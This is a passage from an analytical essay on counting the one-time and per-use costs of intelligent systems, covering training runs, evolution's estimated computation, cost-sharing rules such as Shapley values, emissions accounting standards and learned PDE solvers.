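On resources, Block's machine is an extreme case of the ranking problem. By binary search, it finds one entry among 10^80 in about 266 comparisons. Its replies are as good as its programmers', so they earn as many bits of optimization power, and a score of bits per unit of per-use cost would put the machine far above the people who wrote them. (The area-time measure would not, as light takes billions of years to cross a table that size.)

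The machine ranks last once F is counted. Its programmers had to write every reply, and a reply saves that effort only when a conversation calls for it, so they recover their work only if the number of uses exceeds the number of entries. Hellman's tables save work overall after a few keys because a single pass through the possible keys covers every question an attacker could later ask, and that pass takes no more work than two average searches. Conversation has no such shortcut, and nobody will ever hold 10^80 conversations.

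## Which past costs to count

Block's conversation machine got its replies from its programmers, who got their skill from schools, parents and natural selection. Anyone can trace a one-time cost back in this way, and F grows at every step, so comparing two systems requires deciding where to stop.

### From the training run back to evolution

The most direct past cost of a learned program is the final training run, which produces the version people use. It is also the easiest to measure, because developers can log its computation. Counting only this run assumes that the developer knew beforehand which run would work.

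Developers train small test models, abandon runs that go wrong and try ideas that come to nothing. Counting this work toward a system's total computation assumes that even the failures helped produce that system. If a failed run taught a company how to train all its later models, the computation it used should be divided among them. Leaving research out causes a different error, because research reduces the computation that final runs need. According to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 blog post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, better algorithms made AI training about three times more efficient each year between 2020 and 2025. A model trained a year after an equally good rival would then need about a third of the computation for its final run, but counting only that run leaves out the year of research that made the reduction possible.

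The human labour behind the code and the data is another past cost. Developers know what they pay their own staff, and Cottier and colleagues found that this pay is a large part of development cost. The work of the people who wrote the training text is harder to count as a cost. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) calculates that a person would need about 3,000 years to read the 300 billion word fragments that GPT-3 trained on. Typing them would take at least twice as long.

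Cotra assumes that a human brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP, the arithmetic steps used to measure computation) a second. At that rate, typing GPT-3's training text alone took about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, on the order of a thousand times the computation of the training run. Counting all of this computation toward the model assumes that people wrote the text for its sake. Most of them were writing for their own readers, and the text would exist even if nobody had ever trained a model on it.

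Programmers and writers also had to go to school, which is roughly a person's equivalent of a training run. How much schooling adds depends heavily on whether it is measured in computation or money. Thirteen years of school at a thousand hours a year come to about 5 × 10^22 FLOP of the pupil's brain activity, around a twentieth of what the brain does by the age of 32. Schooling counts for much more when measured in money, because teachers have to be paid.

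Counting schooling assumes that the skill came from school, and it raises the question of whose work produced what the school teaches. A commenter under *Optimization* pointed out that a person with the same genes could build very different things in the early 1900s and today. He thought he might be able to build a motor vehicle himself with a workshop, the internet and a junkyard, but probably only a litter on a desert island. Yudkowsky agreed that a nuclear power plant takes "an economy and a history of science". A rule that counts engineers' schooling but not the work behind the science they learned there draws the line where it is convenient.

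Childhood includes growing, eating, sleeping and learning to see, walk and talk. Counting all of it toward the adult's work treats it purely as preparation, although children also use their brains to get through the day. Evolution is the most distant cost on the list. Including it assumes that one can sensibly assign the cost of a process that produced every species to a person, or to a program that people wrote.

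### Costs already paid

A sunk cost is a past cost that no present choice can recover, so it shouldn't affect what we choose now. Someone deciding what to build should therefore count every future cost, including all the preparation, while someone choosing between minds that already exist should count only what each will cost from now on.

Suppose someone needs 100,000 answers and can use either program from the kilowatt-hour example, the learned one (100,000 kWh to train, 0.01 kWh per answer) or the hand-built one (1,000 kWh to make, 0.1 kWh per answer). The table shows how much energy they would still need, depending on which programs already exist.

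| What already exists | Learned program | Hand-built program | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither program | 101,000 kWh | 11,000 kWh | Hand-built |
| Hand-built only | 101,000 kWh | 10,000 kWh | Hand-built |
| Learned only | 1,000 kWh | 11,000 kWh | Learned |
| Both programs | 1,000 kWh | 10,000 kWh | Learned |

Before either program exists, the comparison includes the work of creating them, and the hand-built one is about nine times as efficient. Once both exist, only running them counts, and the learned one is ten times as efficient. Both rankings are correct for the same programs and the same number of answers. An engineer can use the first ranking to decide which program to build, and a user can use the second to decide which to run.

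The better choice can also change partway through a project. If neither program exists, training and using the learned one for these 100,000 answers takes more energy than building and using the hand-built one. But once 90 per cent of the training is done, finishing it and producing the answers takes 11,000 kWh, the same as the hand-built program would take in total. Beyond that point, finishing the training uses less energy.

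Not every past cost is sunk. For example, a developer can resell its chips after a training run. Other costs recur. A hospital choosing between a doctor and a diagnostic program this year can ignore what medical school cost. A health service planning for the next fifty years has to count training costs, because it will need to train new doctors as the old ones retire, and probably many new versions of the program as well. Evolution's cost won't recur over any planning period, because humans won't have to evolve again.

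None of this settles how to answer "how intelligent is it?", which someone can ask without planning to build or buy anything. Everyday judgments of ability sometimes take preparation into account and sometimes don't. A client judging a lawyer's ability cares about the quality of the advice, not how long the lawyer took to pass the bar exam. But if two pupils get the same mark and one studied ten times as long, most teachers will think the other is brighter.

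The two habits are consistent if the teacher is making a prediction. A pupil who learned this subject quickly will probably learn the next one quickly, so the past cost is evidence about a future cost. The teacher's question is then closer to the user's than to the builder's, except that it includes tasks the mind has never met. The cost of preparing for those tasks is still to come and counts in full, while past preparation matters only as evidence about that cost. This would also explain why Block's machine seems so unintelligent even though each reply takes so little work. A programmer would have to write its replies to any new kind of conversation.

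This reading doesn't cover everything people mean by efficiency, though. Yudkowsky's alternative measure, the amount of prior optimization behind a result, concerns how much work went into making a mind. It is closer to the builder's question, and it is the right measure for somebody studying where minds come from.

### The engineer and evolution

Yudkowsky faced the problem of which past costs to count when he compared evolution with human engineers. *Optimization* calls evolution "stupid by human standards" because engineers use far less time and material than a global ecosystem of millions of species, even though nobody in 2008 could build a butterfly. *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* adds that natural selection takes millions of years to produce a complex new design, while a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. But he also calls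 humans "optimized optimizers handcrafted by natural selection". The afternoon is the per-use cost of the programmer's brain, and evolving that brain was the one-time cost.

The same essay contains a good argument for counting that cost against engineers. Yudkowsky argues that rules such as "test ideas by experiment" contribute less than the brain that applies them, since chimpanzees would gain little from being told the rule. People can learn it quickly because so much has already gone into producing their brains. Cotra gives another reason. Babies may start with priors about faces, language and the edges of objects, and she thinks selection likely tuned the brain's ability to learn over hundreds of millions of generations. If so, engineers learn quickly partly because of that selection. It would also be odd to count the programmers' work as a cost of Deep Blue but ignore what it took to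 produce the programmers.

On the other side, evolution did not select for engineering. The brain that designs a bridge also raises children and tells jokes, and a great deal of selection went into other parts of the body, such as the immune system. The brain would exist whether or not its owner designed the bridge, so the bridge adds nothing to evolution's cost. If evolution is counted, the accounting could also include the planet with liquid water and the star that evolution needed.

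Yudkowsky's comparison also becomes pointless if the engineer's total includes all the time and material evolution used to produce engineers. That total would be evolution's plus one afternoon, so no engineer, however clever, could beat evolution at producing a first design. It is more informative to start both at the same date and let each keep what it has inherited, which for natural selection includes genomes refined by earlier selection. From that date, engineers produce most kinds of new design with far less time and material. Yudkowsky's claim is true of what each adds from then on, but not of the totals.

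Whichever rule one chooses has to apply to both sides of a comparison. If engineers carry evolution's cost, so do the programs they write, and a language model carries it several times over, through its developers and through everyone who wrote its training text. Suppose that evolution's cost is E and that we add it in full to the one-time cost of two programs, A and B. If the programs do equally well, E drops out of F_A − F_B, and the break-even number stays where it was. If they yield different numbers of bits per use, the condition for A to lead becomes

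(b_A F_B − b_B F_A) + (b_A − b_B)E + N(b_A v_B − b_B v_A) > 0.

The middle term favours whichever system gives better answers. In the version of the kilowatt-hour example where the learned program gives 25 bits per answer and the hand-built one gives 20, the learned program took the lead after about 860,000 uses. Adding 395,000 kWh or more to both programs puts it ahead from the first use. If E is large enough, the ranking at any realistic number of uses depends only on answer quality, not on the resources that differ between the two systems.

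A consistent rule must therefore count evolution for both people and machines or for neither. Leaving it out for both still doesn't make a person and a learned program fully comparable, because a network that starts with random settings has to learn during training some of what a baby may inherit. Part of its training run does what evolution did for the baby, and no obvious point in the run corresponds to birth.

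### Estimates of evolution's computation

Cotra made the best-known estimate of how much computation evolution used. She was trying to work out how much it might take to train an AI with as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. She reasoned that if engineers search about as efficiently as natural selection, they will need about as much computation as all animal brains have performed since the first neurons appeared. She called this the evolution anchor.

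The earliest nervous systems probably date from about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds. Next she estimated how much computation animals were doing at any one moment. Nematodes, a group of tiny worms, number about 10^21 today, and she assumed that each does about 10,000 FLOP a second, since one well-studied species has some 7,500 connections between its neurons. Together they do about 10^25 FLOP a second. Seven billion human brains at 10^15 FLOP a second do about 7 × 10^24, which is in the same range, but for most of the past there were far fewer people. She therefore took the average ancestor to be something like a nematode and arrived at

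10^16 seconds × 10^25 FLOP a second = 10^41 FLOP.

The lifetime anchor, by contrast, counts only the computation done by one person's brain. A brain doing 10^15 FLOP a second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, does 10^24 FLOP. By 2022 Google had trained the language model PaLM with about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Cotra also gives figures of 10^27 and 10^28 under the same heading, but these are guesses at what an AI would need. They don't belong in a person's F because they include a large allowance for engineers being worse than nature.

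Part of that allowance comes from comparing human technology with its natural counterparts. Cotra likens the computation a brain does each second to the energy an artefact uses when running, and the computation of growing up to the energy needed to manufacture it. Running energy corresponds to v and manufacturing energy to F. Human artefacts tend to be 10 to 1,000 times worse than nature on running energy but 1,000 to 100,000 times worse on manufacturing energy. The comparison counts growing an organ but not evolving it, so it depends on the same decision about where to stop counting.

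In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Shulman and Bostrom had earlier counted neurons instead of worms. Some 10^19 insects, each with as many neurons as a fruit fly, have 10^24 neurons in total, which they raised to 10^25 to allow for other animals. Simulating one neuron takes about 1 to 10^10 FLOP a second, depending on the level of detail. They calculated that replaying a billion years of this neural activity in one year would take 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP a second, though their own inputs give 10^34 at the lower end. Over a year, the corrected range comes to about 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP, so Cotra's figure lies just below it.

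These totals leave out the animals' environment. Sempere (2022) objected in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* that neurons respond to their surroundings, so anyone rerunning evolution would have to simulate those too. Simulating a world as simple as the video game Minecraft takes about 5 × 10^11 FLOP a second, which is negligible beside 10^25. Simulating the whole Earth in molecular detail would take about 10^60 FLOP in total, according to a criticism collected in Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*. The objection matters much less for dividing up a past cost than for repeating the process, because evolution didn't compute its environment. For that it used sunlight, land and time, which a count in FLOP leaves out.

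Ahuja and Schmidt also made an estimate from energy. They converted the sunlight reaching Earth into computation at a brain's energy efficiency, and got an upper limit of 6 × 10^40 FLOP, slightly below Cotra's estimate. They call their report an unpolished draft, and this result looks wrong. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so Cotra's 10^25 FLOP a second would need about 2 × 10^11 watts, roughly a millionth of that sunlight. The limit from sunlight alone would be nearer 10^47 FLOP, unless only a tiny part of the sunlight counts.

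### Planets where it failed

Planets where life never evolved human-level intelligence may be evolution's counterpart to a company's failed training runs. Shulman and Bostrom write that human-level intelligence may evolve on most planets with life, or may take so much luck that it evolves on only one in 10^1000. Our own existence may not help us tell which is true, because every civilisation, however rare, will find that evolution succeeded on its planet. If only one planet in k succeeds, a search that reliably produces intelligence takes about k times the 10^41 FLOP counted for one planet.

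Philosophers disagree about whether our existence tells us anything about k. Under the self-sampling assumption, observers should reason as if they were a random sample of all observers in some relevant group. If that group is intelligent beings, every member comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, so finding ourselves on one is no evidence about k. The self-indication assumption adds that, other things equal, our existence favours theories with many observers, and therefore a small k. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even if all other evidence made it a trillion trillion times more likely that intelligence is hard to evolve, someone who accepts this assumption should still risk ten billion dollars to win a cent by betting that it isn't. They note that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no evidence.

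Evidence from other animals helps under either assumption. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved memory and tool use separately. Crows and elephants also became clever independently. This suggests that evolution didn't need extraordinary luck to get from the worm to clever animals. It doesn't show that the worm's nervous system was easy to evolve, or that the last stretch to human ability was. Ahuja and Schmidt list a correction of up to a million-fold for selection effects, which would raise the total to as much as 10^47 FLOP.

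Whether to count failed planets also depends on the question. An estimate of what it takes to produce intelligence by blind search should include them, just as a company's budget for a new model should include failed training runs. There is little reason to include them when adding up what went into a particular human mind, because they contributed nothing to evolution on Earth.

### Who shares the bill

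About 10^11 people have ever lived. Dividing evolution's 10^41 FLOP equally among them gives each person a share of 10^30, a million times the 10^24 FLOP of growing up. Counted this way, evolution accounts for practically all of a person's one-time cost.

But most of the 10^41 FLOP comes from worms. Epoch AI points out that the figure includes computation across many branches of the evolutionary tree. Nematodes share a wormlike ancestor with people and octopuses, but their line then split from ours, and their later computation went into the evolution of nematodes. We could instead count only our own line of descent. Suppose, generously, that our ancestors averaged ten billion animals at a time, each with a brain as powerful as a mouse's, which Cotra puts at about 10^12 FLOP a second. The total falls to 10^38 FLOP, and each person's share to 10^27. This still includes animals that left no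 descendants, as it should, because selection works by discarding them.

Another possibility is to keep the full total but assign part of it to other species. The next table assumes a round figure of ten million living animal species and divides humanity's share among everyone who has ever lived.

| Who pays | Share per person, in FLOP | Compared with growing up |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 10^30 | A million times as much |
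| People, for their own ancestral line only | 10^27 | A thousand times as much |
| Ten million species equally | 10^23 | A tenth |
| Every animal that ever lived, equally | 10^10 | About a hundred-trillionth |

The last row assumes that a typical animal lives about a million seconds, or twelve days, so about 10^31 animals have lived since the first neurons. (Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate of 10^30 to 10^40 creatures.) Dividing the 10^41 FLOP equally among them gives 10^10 FLOP each. This is exactly what an average worm's nervous system does in its lifetime, because the 10^41 is the sum of the computation in all those lifetimes. Each worm was using its neurons to find food, whatever else its life contributed to the search.

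The people-only rule therefore treats the ordinary running costs of every animal in history as preparation for human beings. Shulman and Bostrom give another reason to think this excessive. Much of natural selection went into things unrelated to intelligence, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, and an engineer evolving intelligence could skip it. They say this could reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. If we count only what remains, a reduction of 5 orders lowers each person's share from 10^30 to 10^25 FLOP, ten times the computation of growing up. A reduction of 10 orders lowers it to 10^20 FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the computation of growing up.

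## How many uses and users share a past cost

The share of evolution's cost assigned to each person varies enormously with who is counted, and the same problem applies to any one-time cost. For a trained model, the number of uses or users sharing the cost (N) depends on how many machines run the model and how long people keep using it. Dividing the cost is harder when some users need much more from the model than others.

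### Copying and teaching

Training a neural network produces a file of weights, the numbers that training adjusted. Anyone with the file can run the same network on a thousand machines, which spreads the cost of training over the answers from all of them. A surgeon can spread the cost of learning an operation only over her own patients, because her hospital can't copy the changes in her brain into a colleague's. The colleague has to learn the operation too.

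In 2022, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, distinguished between immortal and mortal computation. The knowledge in a program or a set of weights is immortal because it "does not die when the hardware dies", as *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) quotes him. A computation is mortal if its learned settings work only on the machine that learned them.

Two chips give the same results from the same weights only if their components behave almost exactly to specification, and digital chips use a good deal of power to ensure that. Hinton suggested giving up this guarantee and making cheap, low-power hardware whose parts vary unpredictably. Each machine would learn settings that suited its own quirks, so the settings would be useless in any other machine, but it could use far less energy each time it ran. The brain is the obvious working example of such a machine. *The Predictive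 Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023), which extends a learning method Hinton proposed, also describes learning methods of this kind as promising for analog chips and chips modelled on nervous systems.

Suppose M machines perform n uses each. If they can share weights, the average cost per use is F/(Mn) + v. If each has to learn separately, it is F/n + v. The learned program in the kilowatt-hour example needs 100,000 kWh to train and 0.01 kWh per answer. Imagine a mortal version that needs the same energy to train but only 0.001 kWh per answer. With a thousand machines giving a million answers each, the copyable program uses about 0.010 kWh per answer, including training, and the mortal one uses 0.101. With 100 million answers each, the copyable program still uses about 0.010 kWh and the mortal one uses 0.002. The mortal machines use less energy per answer once each has given about 11 million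 answers, and adding more machines hardly changes that number.

A mortal machine can still pass on some of what it has learned. Hinton suggested training a new machine to imitate the old one's answers, much as a pupil learns from a teacher. If the original discovery costs F and teaching it costs F_T per learner, the average cost per use is roughly

F/(Mn) + F_T/n + v.

As more people learn something, each person's share of the discovery cost falls towards zero, but the cost of a learner's own training, F_T, is spread only over that learner's uses. A surgeon who trains for 10,000 hours and then performs 5,000 operations averages two hours of training per operation, whether the world has ten surgeons or a million. Printing makes a textbook cheap to copy, but every reader still has to study it.

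Copies of a model need machines, and machines cost something to make. Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of ML Resource Utilization Requires Model Life Cycle Assessment*, include this in their formula for the full cost of one use:

running cost + H × t/L + (X + T)/N.

Experiments cost X and training costs T, and all N uses of the model over its lifetime share both, so each use's share is (X + T)/N. Making the hardware costs H, and a use that occupies it for time t out of a working life L has a share of H × t/L. Running the model on more machines to serve more people reduces the first share by increasing N, but it doesn't change the second, because each extra machine adds its own manufacturing cost.

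### What ends a system's uses

A model could in principle be used forever, but developers retire models when better ones appear. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026) is a proposed framework for companies that report the emissions of the AI services they buy. For GPT-3.5, which GPT-4 superseded, it recommends spreading the training emissions over the life the model actually had, not the longer one its developer may have expected. Under this method, retiring a model early raises the training emissions assigned to each answer it has already given.

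*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) describes the same risk in terms of time. It adds training energy to the energy of all later use and defines a crossover date, when the energy of use equals the training energy. N reaches F/v on that date, but a model may be retired before then. The paper cites an estimate that inference takes 80 to 90 per cent of all AI computing power. If so, use takes about four to nine times as much computing power as preparation across the industry, although a few very popular models probably account for much of that use.

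Replacing a model early can also prevent its developer from recovering what it spent on development. According to Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable*, OpenAI made a gross profit on running GPT-5 and the products around it. It would recover their development cost if it could keep selling them for long enough, but competition might force it to replace them first.

Retraining limits N differently. If a system needs an update costing R after every T uses, its average cost per use is

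F/N + R/T + v,

and the middle term doesn't shrink however long the system lasts. Suppose the learned program needs 10,000 kWh of retraining after every million answers. This adds 0.01 kWh to each answer, which doubles the cost of running it, and its break-even point against the hand-built program moves from 1.1 million answers to about 1.24 million. If it needs the same retraining after every 100,000 answers, it uses 0.11 kWh per answer before counting the original training. The hand-built program uses 0.1, so the learned one never catches up. Yearly maintenance works the same way, with T as the number of uses in a year, so a system that loses its users costs more per use to maintain.

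A change in the task can end one count of uses and start another. *Guidelines for Assessing the Environmental Impact of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2026), from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, treats bug fixes, updates and retraining as part of one system's life as long as the original requirements stay the same. If the developer changes the requirements, the result counts as a new system. This rule makes clear when to stop counting uses, but not how much of the old training cost to assign to the new system.

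### When nobody knows N

Before a system goes into service, N, the number of answers it will give, is a forecast. Suppose the learned program is equally likely to give 100,000 answers, because something better soon replaces it, or 1.9 million. The expected number is 1 million, and dividing the 100,000 kWh used in training by that gives 0.1 kWh per answer.

But the actual share will be either 1 kWh or about 0.053 kWh, and the average of those is 0.53, more than five times as much. The expected share is always larger than F divided by the expected N, as long as N is uncertain. Halving N adds F/N to each answer's share, while doubling it saves only half of F/N, so bad luck costs more than equally good luck saves. In symbols, if N is equally likely to be μ(1 − d) or μ(1 + d), then

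E[F/N] = (F/μ) × 1/(1 − d²).

Here μ is 1 million and d is 0.9, which gives the factor of 5.3.

Both averages are correct, but one is taken over programs and the other over answers. If a developer trained a hundred such programs, half would end up with a share of 1 kWh, and the average share per program would be about 0.53 kWh. Together the programs would use 10 million kWh of training for about 100 million answers, or 0.1 kWh per answer. The average per answer is much lower because few answers come from the failures. Someone choosing what to build should use the expected N, because total energy use is linear in N. On that basis the hand-built program uses slightly less, with an expected total of 101,000 kWh against 110,000 for the trained program.

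The builder would use even less energy on average by starting with the hand-built program and training the learned one only if people still want answers after the first 100,000. This takes 11,000 kWh if demand stops there and 129,000 kWh if it doesn't, for an average of 70,000 kWh.

Real forecasts of N are much vaguer than an even chance between two numbers. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* estimates the emissions from an imaginary financial firm's use of a leading model to process 17.6 billion tokens a year. It assumes that training the model emitted 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, based on Meta's published figure for Llama 3.3, and that the model will process 10^14 tokens in its lifetime. Developers of leading models disclose neither number. On these assumptions, the firm's share of training emissions is 1.8 tonnes, about a third of its 5.4-tonne footprint. Training would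 make up 83 per cent of the footprint if the model processed 10^13 tokens in its lifetime, and 5 per cent if it processed 10^15.

If we think the three lifetimes equally likely, the expected share of training is 0.37 kg per million tokens, while dividing the training total by the expected lifetime gives 0.027 kg. The framework's proposed default of 0.1 kg lies between them. So the same beliefs about the future can give figures that differ by a factor of nearly 14.

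### One model, many needs

So far we have given every use an equal share of F. That seems fair when the uses are alike, but a developer may sell one pretrained model for purposes that need very different amounts of training. Economists call dividing F among such uses a joint-cost problem.

Suppose a spelling checker needs a model that costs $20 million, a translation service needs one that costs $50 million, and a research assistant needs one that costs $110 million. Building all three would cost $180 million, but the $110 million model can do all three jobs. How should the three users divide its cost?

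Lloyd Shapley, a mathematician and economist, proposed a general answer in 1953. In his method, users join one at a time, and each pays whatever their arrival adds to the cost. These amounts depend on the order in which users join, so each user's share is the average over every possible order.

| Order of arrival | Spelling pays | Translation pays | Research pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling, translation, research | 20 | 30 | 60 |
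| Spelling, research, translation | 20 | 0 | 90 |
| Translation, spelling, research | 0 | 50 | 60 |
| Translation, research, spelling | 0 | 50 | 60 |
| Research, spelling, translation | 0 | 0 | 110 |
| Research, translation, spelling | 0 | 0 | 110 |
| **Average** | **6.67** | **21.67** | **81.67** |

When each user needs everything the less demanding users need and more, a shortcut is to split each part of the cost among the users who need it. All three split the first $20 million, translation and research split the next $30 million, and research pays the last $60 million alone.

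Shapley proved that only this rule meets four conditions. The shares must add up to the total cost. Two users who would add the same amount to every group's cost must pay the same. A user who never adds any cost must pay nothing. If the bill has two parts, such as data and computing, dividing each part separately must give the same result as dividing the whole. The last condition is convenient, but it is hard to see why fairness requires it. In 1985 the economist Peyton Young showed that the last two conditions can be replaced by the requirement that a user's share depend only on what that user adds to each group's cost.

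Other rules divide the same $110 million very differently. The first column, which shows what the least demanding user pays, matters more than the two columns before the last.

| Rule | Spelling | Translation | Research | Who would pay less alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 6.67 | 21.67 | 81.67 | Nobody |
| Nucleolus | 10 | 20 | 80 | Nobody |
| In proportion to the cost of separate models | 12.22 | 30.56 | 67.22 | Nobody |
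| Most demanding user pays everything | 0 | 0 | 110 | Nobody |
| Equal shares | 36.67 | 36.67 | 36.67 | Spelling |
| By number of uses | 99 | 9.9 | 1.1 | Spelling |

The nucleolus, which the mathematician David Schmeidler proposed in 1969, is the division of the cost that makes the smallest saving of any user or group, compared with going alone, as large as possible. The last row applies the plain F/N rule, at 11 cents a use, assuming 900 million uses for spelling, 90 million for translation and 10 million for research. The spelling checker's owner would pay $99 million for something worth $20 million and would leave. The translation user would then make nine-tenths of the remaining uses, owe $99 million and leave as well. Each user would build a separate model, for $180 million in all.

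The rule also decides whether the big model is an efficient spelling checker. A dedicated one costs 2.2 cents a use to build. The big model's share is 0.7 cents under Shapley's rule, which makes it three times cheaper, and 11 cents under the plain F/N rule, which makes it five times dearer. (These figures leave out the per-use cost, which is probably higher for the bigger model.)

Shapley's method requires a cost estimate for a model serving each possible group of users, and developers rarely have these estimates. Three users form seven groups, but twenty applications form more than a million. The shortcut avoids estimating every group only when needs can be ranked on one scale. Translation and research may not fit one scale, since translation needs many languages and research may need more mathematics. Some users are also unknown. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source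 Large Language Model* (2026) points out that strangers can reuse and modify an open model, which limits what any single assessment can cover. It counts the consortium's own work up to validation and leaves inference for a later version.

A simpler rule assigns the whole cost to the first user. In *AgentEvolver*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a software agent that builds new tools while it works and keeps them for later tasks. They count the cost of building a tool, including failed attempts, toward the task that prompted it. This includes the cost in the total, but it makes the first task look inefficient and every later task that uses the tool look efficient.

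### Dividing the carbon emissions of training

Environmental accountants have long had to divide impacts among products that are made together, such as the milk and meat from a dairy herd. They use life-cycle assessment, which adds up a product's impacts from raw materials to disposal and divides them by a functional unit, a stated quantity of service. The International Organization for Standardization sets out the method's framework in ISO 14040 and its detailed requirements in ISO 14044.

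ISO 14044 ranks the ways of handling the environmental impacts of a process shared by several products. Assessors should first try to avoid dividing the impacts, either by splitting the process into separate ones or by widening the study to include all the products. If that fails, they should divide the impacts according to physical relationships, meaning how the impacts change with the amount of each product. If that also fails, they should use other relationships, such as the products' prices.

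Training fits the second step badly because its emissions do not depend on how many tokens each application later processes. Dividing them by tokens is therefore a convention, not a physical relationship. Dividing by price would assign more emissions to the research assistant if its customers paid more. This may come closer to Shapley's answer, but prices also reflect competition and discounts.

*Guidelines for assessing the environmental impact of artificial intelligence systems*, from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, dates from February 2026. ETSI's guidelines, which have the same technical content, reached the final draft stage that April. Both amount to the plain F/N rule, with the addition that assessors should allocate a foundation model's pre-training "by estimated inference volumes and number of derived models where available".

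ETSI doesn't explain how to combine volume of use with the number of derived models. If one derived model handles 900 million uses and another 100 million, dividing by volume gives a 90 to 10 split, while dividing by number gives 50 to 50. ETSI urges caution because growth in AI use will change the volumes significantly, and says that further guidance would help. It also requires assessors to report training separately, so readers who disagree with the division can redo it.

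The Green Software Foundation, an industry group, avoids dividing past costs among uses and users. Its *SCI for AI Specification Ratified* describes a standard with two scores, a provider score that covers development, training and deployment, and a consumer score that covers inference and monitoring. Each party gets a score for the emissions it can reduce, but a customer who compares two models by their consumer scores alone sees only v, the per-use cost. According to the foundation's *Measure AI's Carbon Footprint with Purpose*, the standard was ratified in the last quarter of 2025, with submission to ISO scheduled for the second quarter of 2026.

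*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* also recommends reporting training emissions on a separate line until the field agrees on a convention. It counted more than a dozen working groups that claim to be developing AI emissions standards, and found that companies had not widely adopted any such standard as of August 2026.

The sources disagree about distillation, in which a large "teacher" model produces training data for a smaller "student". *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* compares the student to recycled aluminium, which carries the energy of reprocessing but not that of the original smelting. It assigns the student the computation the teacher used to produce the data, but not the teacher's own training. ETSI assigns the student part of the teacher's training if the teacher is not a foundation model (one that developers can adapt to a wide range of tasks). Assessors then allocate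 the teacher's impacts by the student's estimated inference volume. A teacher that is a foundation model falls under the rule quoted above.

Suppose a teacher that is not a foundation model took 100,000 kWh to train and gives 1 million answers, while its student gives 9 million. The recycling rule assigns 0.1 kWh of the teacher's training to each of the teacher's answers and none to the student's. Pooling the volumes, which is one way to apply ETSI's rule, assigns 0.01 kWh to every answer. The recycling rule encourages developers to distil, which its proponents consider an advantage. But a developer could exploit it by training an enormous teacher, never releasing it and selling only the student. The teacher's training energy would then not be assigned to any answers, and the student would look far more efficient than it was.

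### Average and marginal accounting

All these rules divide a total among its users, which is average accounting. Marginal accounting includes only the change in the total from adding a use. One more question to an existing model adds only v, because the training cost is already sunk. If each use is assigned only its marginal cost, the assigned costs add up to Nv and leave out F. Shapley's rule also starts from marginal costs, but it averages them over every order in which users could be added, and these averages add up to the total.

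It might seem that training would enter the marginal cost in the long run, since a developer who expects more uses will train more. With the trade-off between training and inference described earlier, v = kF^(−α), it doesn't. The lowest possible total cost of N uses is

C(N) = F + NkF^(−α), with F chosen to minimise it.

At the minimum, a small change in F leaves the total almost unchanged, because the extra training costs about as much as it saves in running. The slope of C(N), which is the marginal cost, is therefore kF^(−α), or v. The average cost is (1 + α)v, because F/N equals αv at the best split. With the exponent from Hex, the average cost is 2.18 times the marginal cost. Marginal accounting therefore leaves the training cost unassigned, even when the developer has chosen the best split.

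The distinction matters for electricity too. Average accounting assigns each kilowatt-hour the grid's total emissions divided by its total output. Long-run marginal accounting uses the emissions of the power plants that companies build because demand has risen. The two can differ widely where old nuclear plants keep the average low but new demand leads to new gas plants. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* describes the long-run marginal rate as arguably better suited to data centres, which are large enough to affect what gets built, but notes that few people use it and that its methods are disputed. The ISO (2024) standard for the carbon intensity of software has a clause on marginal intensity.

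Comparing carbon emissions instead of energy can move a break-even point, because training and use often take place on different grids. Suppose the learned program trains on electricity that emits a tenth as much carbon as the electricity it runs on, and the hand-built program uses only the dirtier electricity. The learned program's training then emits as much carbon as 10,000 kWh of the dirtier electricity, and its break-even point against the hand-built program falls from 1.1 million answers to (10,000 − 1,000)/(0.1 − 0.01), or 100,000.

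Counting contracts for clean power can reduce the one-time carbon emissions of training to zero. Meta reports that training Llama 3.3 emitted 11,390 tonnes at the average carbon intensity of the local grids, and zero tonnes after counting its purchases of renewable electricity. By the second figure, training adds no emissions per use, however many uses there are.

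## Learned programs compared with hand-built ones

Scientists have spent decades writing programs that solve partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as pressure or heat vary over space and time. A classical program lays a grid over the problem and calculates an answer from scratch for every new car body or oil reservoir. In the past ten years, researchers have also trained neural networks to solve these equations. They run a classical program on many example problems, fit a network to its solutions, and then solve each new problem with one quick pass through the network. Papers about these networks often report speedups of a hundred or a thousand times, but these figures usually compare only per-use costs.

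### A floor set by the training data

In an October 2026 review, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations*, measured every cost in classical solves. Suppose the classical program takes time c per problem and the network takes c/S, so that S is the speedup. The network learned from M solved examples, each of which took γc to produce, and training it took as long as τ classical solves. If the classical program's own one-time cost counts as zero, the usual break-even formula becomes

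N* = (γM + τ) / (1 − 1/S),

and the network never breaks even if S is 1 or less.

Each use of the network saves at most the one classical solve it replaces. If researchers solved 1,000 examples to train it, even a network that answered instantly would need at least 1,000 uses to recover that computation, and more to recover the computation used in training. This minimum assumes that solving an example takes at least as much computation as solving a later problem (γ ≥ 1), and that someone solved the examples for this network. It doesn't apply if the data already existed for another purpose, and it is lower if a faster, less accurate program can supply the examples.

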